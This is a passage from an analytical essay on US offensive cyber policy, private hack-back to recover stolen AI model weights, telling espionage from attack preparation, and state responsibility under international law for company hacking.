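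Defend forward is part of a broader approach that the US military's Cyber Command calls persistent engagement. The command's 2018 vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, describes shaping rivals' behavior through continuous operations. Rivals are in American networks every day, so a force that operates only within its own networks can only react. General Paul Nakasone, who led the command at the time, later wrote that defending military networks "requires executing operations outside our military networks", according to FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020).

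The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023), the most recent Pentagon cyber strategy found in a limited search, replaced the 2018 document but kept the "policy of defending forward", under which the department had carried out "a significant number" of operations. President Trump's March 2026 strategy promises to help companies disrupt adversaries' networks and gives no sign of a retreat from that policy.

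### Whose network is it?

The diplomatic risk of an operation depends largely on who owns the network. The risk is lowest when an ally invites US teams onto its network. Cyber Command has sent teams to Macedonia, Ukraine and Montenegro to help defend their networks. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, calls these missions innocuous because they did not necessarily involve "red space", meaning an adversary's own systems.

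Operations in red space are more dangerous. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, and sent messages to individual Russian hackers to show that it knew who they were. The troll farm was formally a private company, so the US military has already targeted a foreign firm. In 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy drone, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian assets. Chesney describes that operation as de-escalatory because the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes.

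Other operations pass through countries uninvolved in the dispute. QTFY, the Chinese state-sponsored group whose domains the FBI seized in August 2026, sent its traffic through everyday devices in more than 130 countries, according to MeriTalk's *FBI, DOJ Seize China-Linked Hacking Platforms Targeting Federal Agencies*. Anyone who traced that traffic back would soon be accessing routers that belong to strangers. US agencies disagree about how to treat such countries. In 2016 they argued over whether to warn allies before Cyber Command removed Islamic State material from servers in the allies' territory, The Washington Post reported in 2017.

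The staging server in the theft described earlier is also in a neutral country. If a developer accessed it without the owner's consent and the local government found out, the developer would have no embassy to help resolve the dispute.

### How approval became easier in 2018

Cyber Command needed faster approval to operate continuously. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that the approval process was "frozen solid" when he arrived. That year the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent operations. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reports that the Biden administration later planned to revise the memorandum to give other agencies a formal way to object to operations that worried them.

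The memorandum was secret even from Congress for over a year. After reading it, Democratic congressman Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

Congress removed another obstacle to secret military hacking. Under US law, a covert action is an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, and the president must personally approve it in a written document called a finding. Officials had argued for years about whether secret military hacking required one. In their report on the annual defense bill, congressional negotiators complained that the Pentagon had trouble getting its missions approved (U.S. Congress, 2018). The resulting law classifies secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which needs no finding.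 The president or the defense secretary must still authorize each operation, and the secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain operations intended to have effects abroad.

The same law authorizes Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them is running an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks on the US government or people. One theft of model weights might not meet that test, but officials could treat it as part of a campaign. In April 2020 a group of senators wrote to Nakasone about foreign hacking of pandemic research and urged him to consider defending forward. A developer whose weights were stolen could ask senators to write a similar letter, which would be far safer than hacking back.

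The 2018 law also makes it harder for a developer to convince anyone that it acted alone. It expressly covers operations in which the US role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Foreign officials who know this would expect Washington to deny involvement in a military operation as firmly as in a private one.

### Does constant contact teach restraint?

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the theory behind persistent engagement, most fully in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. Goldman led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision, so the three are not detached observers.

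Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states are in constant contact because their networks are connected. Any state can gain by exploiting a rival's weaknesses, and threats of punishment rarely stop it because each intrusion is too small to be worth a war. A state therefore has to keep acting to be secure. But rivals also want to avoid war, so they mostly stay below the level at which hacking would do the damage of an armed attack. Each gradually learns what the other will tolerate by acting and watching the response. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition", although states have not signed a formal agreement.

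For example, suppose one state's spies copy files from another's ministries for years, and the victim only removes the intruders and complains. Then the spies' government briefly cuts power to a city, and the victim does the same in return. Both governments now know fairly well where the limit is, without having negotiated it.

Critics doubt that states will learn the same lesson from these exchanges. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, agreed in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* that Cyber Command had diagnosed the problem correctly. But he worried, there and in a longer 2019 article, that US operations might provoke rivals to do more rather than make them more cautious. In the short run the two outcomes can look the same, because a rival needs time to prepare its response. Chesney notes that a Chinese scholar, a former colonel in the People's Liberation Army,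 called the new posture destabilizing. Nakasone insisted that it would not lead to "all out war".

Even if the theory is right about states, it offers little reassurance about private companies. Tacit limits work only if each side knows who did what. A developer has no history of contact with the rival state's hackers, and it doesn't know which targets Washington has deliberately left alone. If it deleted files at a foreign AI company and that country's officials blamed the US government, they might conclude that Washington had changed the limits, when Washington might not know that anything had happened.

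### How companies already take part

American companies already contribute to these operations. The Department of Defense noted in 2018 that the private sector owns most US infrastructure, and promised joint planning and training with companies that are "critical enablers of military operations". It also planned to use contractors and buy more commercial cyber tools. Contractors have traditionally had less room to carry out the attacks themselves. Chesney describes one long-standing reading of traditional military activity that required service members to both command the operation and carry it out.

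Companies also supply intelligence. Lumen Technologies, a US telecommunications company, tracked QTFY's infrastructure for about a year, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026). Lumen concluded that the group was an "infrastructure quartermaster" that found targets for other Chinese hackers and hid their tracks. AI developers do similar work when they report how foreign spies have used their models.

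Some companies act alongside the government through the courts. In October 2024 the Justice Department seized 41 domains that Russian intelligence agents and their proxies had used, while Microsoft filed a civil action against 66 more. The department called this "operational collaboration". Microsoft didn't hack any systems, but it and the department coordinated their timing, and a Russian official could reasonably see the two actions as a joint operation.

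Chinese officials have another reason to make that assumption. US prosecutors allege that QTFY worked through a private company in Nanjing that sold hacking services to China's main civilian intelligence agency and its military. If so, officials in Beijing know from experience how easily a state can hire private hackers.

### The FBI's route through the courts

The FBI disrupts foreign hackers under court orders. On August 26, 2026, it seized domains that supported two QTFY platforms, which the Justice Department (2026) identified as QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them. It had code for more than 200 attacks and processed over 2 million tasks on one day in 2024. QTRouter hid where the traffic came from by sending it through hijacked devices and rented servers.

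The FBI disabled both platforms through three domains. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), the domains were built into the platforms, which needed them to communicate and to check that users had permission. The FBI could therefore shut the platforms down without entering a computer in China.

It used the same approach on October 8 against seven domains linked to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company. Zhang (2026), in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*, reports that two days earlier, a magistrate judge had approved a warrant to redirect the domains to FBI-controlled servers. The case also shows how quickly hackers can recover. The FBI had dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices linked to the company in September 2024, but in March 2026 investigators found a server hosting one of the company's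 hacking tools.

The FBI also sometimes enters victims' computers. In 2025 it removed Chinese surveillance malware from more than 4,200 computers in the United States. The FBI's first public cyber strategy, released on September 9, 2026, includes a program for court-authorized tools that collect information or disrupt systems remotely, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. But an American warrant does not make a search lawful in another country. If the staging server were abroad, the developer's best option would probably be to have the FBI ask the local police for help. The FBI has cyber specialists at US embassies who work with allied services.

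A court order is a public document, so foreign governments can read what the FBI did and why. But in August, US officials made the seizure sound like a military operation. John Eisenberg, the Justice Department's national security chief, spoke of "going on the offensive". FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau was working to "shape adversary behavior", which is almost the wording of Cyber Command's 2018 vision. The Cyber National Mission Force, a unit of Cyber Command, also joined the FBI and the NSA in publishing the technical warning about QTFY.

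Beijing objected to the accusation and made the same one against the US. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the US "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). He said that American operations such as the alleged break-in at China's National Time Service Center were pre-positioning, meaning that the US was gaining access in peacetime to carry out large-scale sabotage later. In the reported remarks, he asked for talks, threatened no countermeasures and did not call the seizure itself an intrusion. Beijing might well have reacted differently if the FBI, or a company, had entered a computer in China.

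### The CIA says it is spying on Chinese AI companies

On September 8, 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the US was spying on China more broadly, including on Chinese companies. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, says he considered companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets. He argued that valuable information about these technologies is in the private sector, or its closest equivalent in China. On the same day, US agencies published their advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distillation.

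US officials have traditionally accepted spying for national security but condemned stealing secrets to help a country's own companies. Ellis did not say that the CIA would give Chinese secrets to American firms. But in May 2025 he had told Axios that a top priority was helping US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in fields including AI (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). A Chinese official reading the two statements together could easily suspect that an American AI developer would benefit from the CIA's spying.

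China's Commerce Ministry replied on September 11. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), it accused Washington of "bandit logic" and demanded an end to all espionage against China and its companies. It also said China had "ample means" to punish offenders under laws such as its Counter-Espionage Law. In a fuller version of the statement, which Global Times published, the ministry cited a 2014 US presidential directive against collecting trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. Trump and Xi still held their summit later that month.

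A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *三问美国情报头子* (2026), grouped Ellis's remarks with two FBI domain seizures and the distillation advisory, and presented the American accusations as a single effort to hold China back. One commentary may not reflect what officials believe, but if they see US policy this way, a legal distinction between the FBI, the CIA and a private company will matter little to them.

Suppose Chinese investigators find an American intruder in an AI company's network, and they think that 19 out of 20 such intruders work for the US government. This intruder is looking only for one developer's weights, which they consider three times as likely if the developer is acting alone. That lowers the odds that the government is responsible from 19:1 to 19:3, or about 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but Ellis's statement gives the investigators a good reason to start with high odds of government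 involvement. The developer could insist that it acted alone, and Washington could confirm it, but the investigators would expect to hear the same from both if the intruder worked for the CIA.

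## Can the owner of a network tell spying from preparation for an attack?

The owner of a network usually can't tell at first whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Spies and saboteurs begin with the same work and differ mainly in what they intend to do later, which doesn't show up in a log. The owner can collect clues over time but may have to act before they settle the question. A developer that secretly searched a foreign network for its stolen weights would leave similar traces, even if it considered itself neither a spy nor a saboteur.

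### Why the early stages look alike

An intruder first gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. That usually opens only a small part of the network, so he looks for an administrator's password to widen his access. He also makes sure he can return if the owner closes off his first way in, which security people call persistence. Then he maps the network to learn what each machine does, who runs it and where the backups are. He takes these steps whether he is a spy looking for files to copy or a saboteur looking for machines to break.

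Sabotage can take even more preparation than spying. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that a state can't do serious, targeted damage by hacking unless it starts well in advance. It has to enter the target, study it and sometimes test its code on a replica. In peacetime, this preparation looks like a long, quiet spying operation.

Cruder attacks take less work. Hackers used wipers, programs that erase disks, against the oil company Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company. Buchanan notes that these attacks needed no more access than purely defensive spying does. An intruder who has only looked around may therefore already be able to erase a great deal. His intentions can also change overnight, according to Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, so an owner who correctly identifies a spy can't be sure that he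 won't attack later.

### Which clues help?

The type of target is often the best clue. A foreign ministry's email server holds many secrets, but a water pump's controller holds very few, so an intruder who breaks into the controller probably wants to be able to stop the pump. Intrusions into telephone networks are harder to judge, because the intruder may want either to listen to calls or to cut them off.

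The data an intruder takes can also help the owner tell the two apart. Spies copy documents, while someone preparing an attack may need little more than passwords and network diagrams. But a spy who has just broken in won't have copied much either.

Destructive code written for one particular machine, such as a turbine controller, is strong evidence of preparation for an attack. A general tool that can delete files is much weaker evidence, because every operating system has a delete command and spies use it to erase logs that would expose them. Many intruders also use the administrative tools already on the network, a method called "living off the land", which leaves investigators almost no foreign code to examine.

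A long period without damage is weak evidence that an intruder doesn't plan to cause any. A professional hacker wrote for Brookings that an intruder has no reason to turn off a machine that holds sensitive information. But a saboteur waiting for a war would also leave it running.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, and customers installed the update themselves. In the *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and two intelligence bodies said that the hack had affected about 18,000 customers. They said the hackers had gone further into a much smaller number, including fewer than ten US government agencies. They called the hack "an intelligence gathering effort" and said it was probably Russian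 in origin.

The choice of victims supports that judgment. The hackers had a possible way into thousands of networks but pursued only a few, presumably those with secrets worth reading. Chatham House's *The SolarWinds hack* found no sign that they had altered or deleted data. Some politicians still assumed the hack was more than spying. Just Security quotes Senator Dick Durbin calling it "virtually a declaration of war".

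In April 2021 the White House (2021) blamed the SolarWinds hack on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It described the hack as espionage, but said it had let the SVR "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems. Insurance Journal's *Russian Spy Agency SVR Responsible for SolarWinds Hack* (2021) reports that the Treasury Department also stressed the scale of the hack and Russia's record. So even when US officials were confident that the intruders had come to spy, they worried about what else the access allowed.

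The intrusion is an established fact, because victims found it in their own systems. The US government assessed that its purpose was espionage, and several outside experts agreed.

### Volt Typhoon

The US agencies reached a different conclusion about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 they wrote in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. They had high confidence in this assessment and gave several reasons:

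- The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water, and some were on Guam, a US island with large military bases.
- The hackers stole passwords, explored the network and then did very little.
- They came back for newer passwords. In one case they probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years.
- They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years.
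- They tested ways to reach the equipment that runs physical processes. In one confirmed case they got into a control system and were in a position to reach another.

Long-term access and stolen passwords are also common in espionage. The interest in control systems is much harder to explain as espionage, though a spy might study a rival's power grid simply to tell his generals how it works. OODA Loop (2024) noted that the group's exposed activity had so far stayed within espionage, although John Hultquist of Mandiant thought its targets showed that it intended to cause major shutdowns.

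US investigators confirmed the break-ins, but the government has only inferred the group's purpose. The evidence for that inference is good, and it comes mostly from the group's pattern of behavior rather than from destructive code or actual damage.

### The National Time Service Center

China has made a similar accusation against the United States, with less public evidence. On October 19, 2025, its Ministry of State Security claimed that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and maintains Beijing Time. Communications networks and many other systems rely on Beijing Time.

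The ministry said that the operation began on March 25, 2022 with the phones of the center's staff, and that from April 18, 2023 the NSA used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers (Bloomberg Law, *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency*, 2025). It also said that the NSA had used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" (Fortune, 2025). The ministry warned that damage to the center could have disrupted communications, finance and power. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, a state media article (Cui, 2025), added transportation and space launches to the list.

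These claims are about what could have happened. The reported acts, such as taking data from phones and logging in with stolen passwords, fit espionage as well as they fit preparation for an attack. The ministry's best argument is the choice of target. A timing system holds few secrets, so an intruder who wanted to reach it may well have wanted the ability to tamper with it. But the center's staff could interest an ordinary spy if they knew about military or space projects.

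A limited search found no independent confirmation of the break-in or its purpose, so both remain claims by the Chinese government. But its inference about the clock is much like the US government's inference about water utilities.

### Buchanan's argument

Political scientists have discussed the "security dilemma" since the 1950s. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbor feels less safe and arms too. Both end up in more danger, although neither wanted a war. Buchanan argues that hacking produces the same problem in three steps.

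States that want the option of attacking a network have to break in early, even if they hope never to attack. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) describes a US operation called Nitro Zeus, in which American hackers entered Iran's financial, transportation and air defense systems in case talks over its nuclear program failed.

States also break into networks to defend themselves. According to a document leaked by Edward Snowden and described by Buchanan, the NSA targeted Byzantine Candor, the Chinese hacking group also known as APT1. It first watched the hackers from intermediate machines they were using, then broke into five of the computers from which they launched their operations. There it found information about future targets and the source code of new tools, which helped American defenders. The NSA had in effect carried out steps 3 and 4 of active defense. If Chinese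 officials had discovered the American hackers deep inside their systems, they would have had no way to check that the purpose was defensive.

For this reason, Buchanan concludes, a state will see any intrusion into an important network as a threat. He expects its leaders to consider how much they trust the intruder's government, how critical the network is and how dangerous they think hacking is in general. They may decide that the intruder is only preparing for a contingency, or that an attack is close and they should act first. Kello adds that a state can observe a rival's troops by satellite but knows little about the power or targets of the rival's hacking tools, so it has less evidence to correct its fears.

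### Objections

However, Chatham House notes that international law does not prohibit espionage as such and that states largely accept it because they all do it. When the United States discovered in 2015 that China had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, reacted with something close to professional respect. This tolerance suggests that officials usually start by assuming that an intruder is a spy, though it doesn't help a network's owner identify one.

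Jon Lindsay makes a better argument in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book. Access is valuable for spying, and an intruder who uses it to break something will probably lose it. Most intruders therefore have good reason to keep watching, and owners know this. Lindsay also points out that states hit by hacking have mostly responded with restraint. But his argument would not apply to an AI developer at step 5, which wants to delete a file and has little further use for the access, so it has a saboteur's incentives.

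Another reviewer, Nina Kollars, objects that Buchanan focuses on states when many skilled hackers work for themselves or move in and out of government service. She suggests that a state may hold back if it can't tell whether a rival government was behind an intrusion. This would help a private company, but officials can also mistake private hackers for a hostile state. In his reply, Buchanan recalls Solar Sunrise, a series of break-ins at US military networks in 1998. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to strike, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who did it for fun.

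Rebecca Slayton, the third reviewer, warns that the fear of hacking comes partly from people who benefit from it, such as officials who want bigger budgets and companies that sell security. Buchanan answers a related criticism by saying that even mistaken perceptions create security dilemmas. He is right, but Slayton's point still means that a government's public alarm is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

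### Why a small risk can justify precautions

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why an owner may prepare for an attack that he thinks is unlikely. Suppose that 10 percent of serious intrusions are preparation for an attack and the rest are spying. Investigators then find a tool that can delete data. Everyone who prepares an attack has such a tool, but so do 80 percent of spies.

| Purpose | Intrusions | Intrusions with the tool |
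|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack | 100 | 100 |
| Spying | 900 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

Of the 820 intruders with the tool, 100 are preparing an attack. Finding the tool raises the probability of an attack from 10 percent to only about 12 percent, because the tool is almost as common among spies. A clue that is rarer among spies would raise the probability much more. If 60 percent of attackers and 3 percent of spies try to access control systems, 60 of the 87 intruders who do so, or 69 percent, are preparing an attack.

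Suppose that a missed attack would cost the owner 100, and that a precaution costing 5 would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of an attack is above 5 percent, so it was already worth taking before anyone found the tool, when the probability was 10 percent. It would stop being worth taking only if the owner found evidence that was more than about twice as likely to come from a spy as from an attacker.

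This supports Buchanan's claim that states must plan for the worst, but it does not make escalation rational. The precaution might be changing passwords or disconnecting some machines, which threatens nobody. To justify a counterattack that would cost 50, the owner would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the intruder was preparing an attack, even if the counterattack was certain to work. The dangerous cases are between these two. For example, the owner might break into the intruder's own network to find out what he is planning, and the intruder's government would then have to judge whether that was spying or preparation for an attack.

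### A search for stolen weights in a data center

In the theft described earlier, a developer that reached step 4 would be searching the rival company's data center. To find every copy of the weights, its team would need administrator access to many storage machines and a map of the network that included the backups. The team could compare the fingerprints of the files there with its own model's fingerprint. It would not have to take the weights, because the developer already has them.

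The data center's investigators would see an intruder who had gained wide access, looked closely at backups and taken almost no data. In these respects the search would look more like Volt Typhoon than SolarWinds. A saboteur also looks for backups, because destroying them makes the damage permanent. The investigators may not know that the company holds stolen weights, and if they don't, they would have little reason to think the intruder was looking for them.

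Suppose, in the calculation above, that half of attackers and 10 percent of spies search widely but copy almost nothing, whether or not they have the deletion tool. Among the intruders with the tool, 50 attackers and 72 spies would fit this pattern, so observing it raises the probability of an attack from 12 to about 41 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a developer could look more dangerous by copying fewer files.

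If the team had brought the tool to delete the weights, the suspicion would also be partly correct, because the team would be planning to destroy data, though only one company's copies of one model. The investigators could not tell from the tool or the access whether the team meant to delete one file or everything. If the data center also served banks or government offices, the harm from a missed attack could be 500 instead of 100, and the same precaution would be worth taking whenever the probability of an attack was above 1 percent.

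The team could make its purpose somewhat clearer by staying away from the systems that control power and cooling, which it doesn't need to touch to find a file. CISA and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon's access could let it manipulate the cooling of server rooms. The team could also leave the logs intact and avoid creating a way back in. This would reassure the owner only if he believed he had found all of the team's traces, and it would make the search easier to detect and harder to finish.

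Leaving a way back in would be risky even if the team never used it. When Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, they left remote-control programs in tens of thousands of networks. Other criminals could exploit these programs, including for ransomware, according to an article in Lawfare. The data center's owner would have to prepare for anyone who might find the opening, not just the developer.

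The developer also can't count on officials to treat a search as harmless just because it only collects information. The White House's own August 2026 memorandum defines surveillance to include collecting information for later effects operations. The data center's owner would probably respond to a search by copying its most valuable files to disconnected drives, which would also put the stolen weights beyond the developer's reach.

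## When does a foreign state hold the home government responsible for a company's hacking?

International law makes a government responsible for a company's hacking only if the two are closely linked, for example because the company used powers the government gave it or followed the government's instructions. The US government would not be responsible if a US developer searched a foreign network on its own initiative, but it almost certainly would be if a company in the August 2026 programme did so. In practice, governments often blame each other on much less evidence than the law requires.

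Legal attribution means treating an act as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. Neither a public accusation nor tracing an intruder to an address in a particular country establishes it.

### The rules

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept them as customary law, which binds every state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies them to hacking. Two Chinese and two European lawyers wrote it, so it shows where experts from both sides agree, although the lawyers don't speak for their governments.

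Four of the articles matter most for companies:

| Article | Whose acts count as the state's | Example | If they exceed their orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state | The NSA or Cyber Command | The state is still responsible |
| 5 | People or companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A security firm under contract for national cyber defense | The state is still responsible |
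| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A criminal whom a spy agency asks to break into a server | The state is usually not responsible for the excess |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | Militants who seize an embassy and then win official backing | The state is responsible only for what it adopts |

The example for Article 11 is a real case, the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran by militants who apparently had no orders from the Iranian government. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. Chen and colleagues say that a government must clearly and explicitly identify the conduct and assume responsibility for it, so approval alone is not enough.

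A state is responsible for a company's hacking only if the act is attributable to the state and also breaches an obligation it owes to another state. Governments disagree about when hacking breaches such an obligation. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, an essay by a security consultant who spent 11 years advising governments against such programmes, notes that the United States has publicly rejected the idea that customary law forbids every cyber operation without consent. On that view, secretly searching a rival company's network may break no international rule, even if the searchers work for the US government. Deleting files there would be harder to defend because it does damage.

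### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 does not define how much control a state needs to have, and two international courts have given different answers.

In the 1980s the United States financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that the US therefore controlled the contras and was responsible for everything they did. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held the US responsible for its own support, but attributed the contras' acts to the US only where it had taken part in particular operations and directed them. Lawyers call this test "effective control". According to Chen and colleagues, the state must control the specific operation from start to finish and have the power to make it fail.

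The other answer came in 1999, in the war crimes case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's links to the Bosnian Serb forces. They required only "overall control", which meant that Belgrade had to help plan and supervise the forces' military operations as well as finance and equip them, but did not have to direct each operation.

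Suppose an intelligence agency pays a hacking group and helps plan its work for the year, but the group decides by itself to attack a particular hospital. The agency might have overall control of the group, but it did not have effective control of that attack.

The International Law Commission plays down the conflict because the Tadić judges were dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for states. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding 2017 study of how international law applies to hacking, uses the same test. NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia invited the experts who wrote the manual.

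Critics say that the effective control test lets states avoid responsibility by using proxies, since a government can plan or assist an operation while deliberately keeping its involvement below the threshold. Chen and colleagues take this criticism seriously but conclude that overall control has not yet become the rule for hacking. Overall control would not solve the problem, because the judges designed it for organized armed groups, and many hackers belong to loose networks with no clear command. It would also fit a software company poorly.

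### A developer acting alone

In the theft described earlier, suppose the developer's executives decide to hack into the rival company's data center to look for the stolen weights, and nobody in government knows. The search is not an act of the United States, even though the developer is American, its traffic comes from Virginia, and the US government would be glad to see the weights deleted.

The rival state would also have to produce the evidence. Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof, so that the state from whose territory an attack came would have to show it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues agree that the law does not currently require this.

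Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, the US government could become responsible for a company's hack afterwards by adopting it as its own. A spokesman who said that the thieves had got what they deserved would only be expressing approval, which is not enough, but if the president said "we took our model back", foreign lawyers could argue that he had adopted the operation. A government that wanted to stay out of the dispute would have to be careful about taking credit.

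### A developer with official encouragement

Encouraging, funding, equipping or tolerating a company's hacking is not enough to attribute it to the state. Even if a senator urged developers on television to recover their stolen weights, and the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute them, the hacking would not be attributable to the United States. The promise in the March 2026 cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector" is also too general to make it so.

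Chen and colleagues count a specific request as an instruction, even if it isn't detailed. If a White House official phoned the developer's security chief and asked her to find out whether the weights were in a certain data center, the search could become an act of the United States, even without a contract. The US government would know about the call, though the rival state would have trouble proving that it took place.

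A US official might give a developer the address of a rival's server without asking it to do anything. If the developer then broke in, the US would probably not be responsible for the break-in under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, but it might be responsible for its own help.

The proposals to change US law would also have different effects abroad. Tom Graves's bill would have removed criminal penalties for some hack-back, but the government would not have asked anyone to do it, so companies would probably still have been acting for themselves. An operation under a letter of marque would be hard to describe as private, because the government would have commissioned it.

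### A company in the August 2026 programme

The August 2026 White House memorandum uses nearly the same words as the articles. Article 8 covers those who act on a state's instructions or "under the direction or control of" that state. Under the memorandum, companies act "under the control and oversight of the Federal Government" and "under the direction of the United States Government".

Each operation needs written approval and direction, which is very close to effective control, so the programme would probably meet even the stricter test from the Nicaragua case.

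Article 5 may apply too. Chen and colleagues say that a government can confer public authority by executive order or contract, and give the example of a security company with a formal mandate to neutralize foreign cyber threats. The memorandum also describes the programme as part of operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement", and law enforcement is a governmental function.

The difference between the articles matters if a company exceeds its instructions. Suppose the officials approve a search of one server and the company wipes the whole network. If only Article 8 applies, the US could argue that the company disregarded its instructions and acted on its own. Under Article 5, the US would remain responsible as long as the company was still acting in its official role. Since contractors have no immunity at home for unauthorized conduct, wiping the network could leave the company liable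 in an American court and the US government responsible abroad.

### The price of federal control

The programme relies on the law enforcement exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The more closely officials supervise an operation, the easier it is to argue that the exemption applies, but close supervision also gives a foreign government the evidence it needs to attribute the operation to the United States. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* makes this argument and concludes that Washington cannot both rely on the exemption and avoid attribution.

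WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's client alert, presents the same feature as reassuring. It describes the programme as a framework for contractors who support government operations, not as hack-back. That description is probably better, but it supports the essay's point, because states are responsible for what their contractors do on their behalf. US approval would not excuse the operation either, because under Article 3 domestic law cannot make an internationally wrongful act lawful.

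This loss of deniability has some benefits. If the US openly controls an operation, an angry foreign government knows whom to contact, and American officials have a strong reason to reject reckless proposals. The memorandum also requires procedures, including a Justice Department review, for activity that affects US obligations under international law. However, as the essay points out, the memorandum creates no channel for notifying a state whose networks an operation has affected.

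Attribution may also expose the United States to lawsuits abroad. WilmerHale notes that the UK Supreme Court recently ruled in *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi* that foreign states have no immunity from tort claims over hacking operations against individuals in the UK. It is less clear whether the ruling would help a small British business if an American contractor searched its server.

### Responsibility without control

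A state may also break a duty of its own by letting someone else's hacking continue. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies it to hacking. Under the manual, a state should take feasible measures against known operations that have serious consequences for another state, but it need not prevent every intrusion.

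Suppose the FBI learned on Tuesday that the developer was deleting files in the rival's data center and did nothing to stop it. The deletion would still not be an act of the US government, but the rival state could complain about the FBI's inaction from that day on. The US would struggle to claim it had no way to stop the developer, because hacking back is a federal crime.

Whether due diligence is binding law is disputed. In 2021 the US said it had not found enough support in state practice to call due diligence a general obligation. The European members of Chen's group think a state must at least stop a wrongful operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure. The Chinese members put more weight on the accuser's duty to produce evidence.

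Whatever the US's legal position, its March 2026 executive order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, tells the secretary of state to demand that foreign governments act against criminal groups within their borders. A government that discovered an American developer had hacked into one of its data centers could reasonably make the same demand of Washington.

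### Why only states can take countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a state may take against another state that has wronged it. It must aim to make the other state comply with the law, not to punish it. It must also be proportionate and must not involve force. For example, a state whose power company has suffered a cyberattack might disable the server that the attacking state used.

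The International Law Commission's articles allow only states to take countermeasures, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the same view. A developer that deletes its stolen weights is therefore not taking a countermeasure, even if the rival government ordered the theft. The US government could take a countermeasure through a contractor, because the contractor's act would then count as the government's own.

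But the US would first need a wrongful act by the other state, and the theft of weights may not be one, because international law does not prohibit espionage as such. The sanctions the US imposed in October 2026 avoid this problem, because a state may restrict trade for its own reasons unless it has promised not to.

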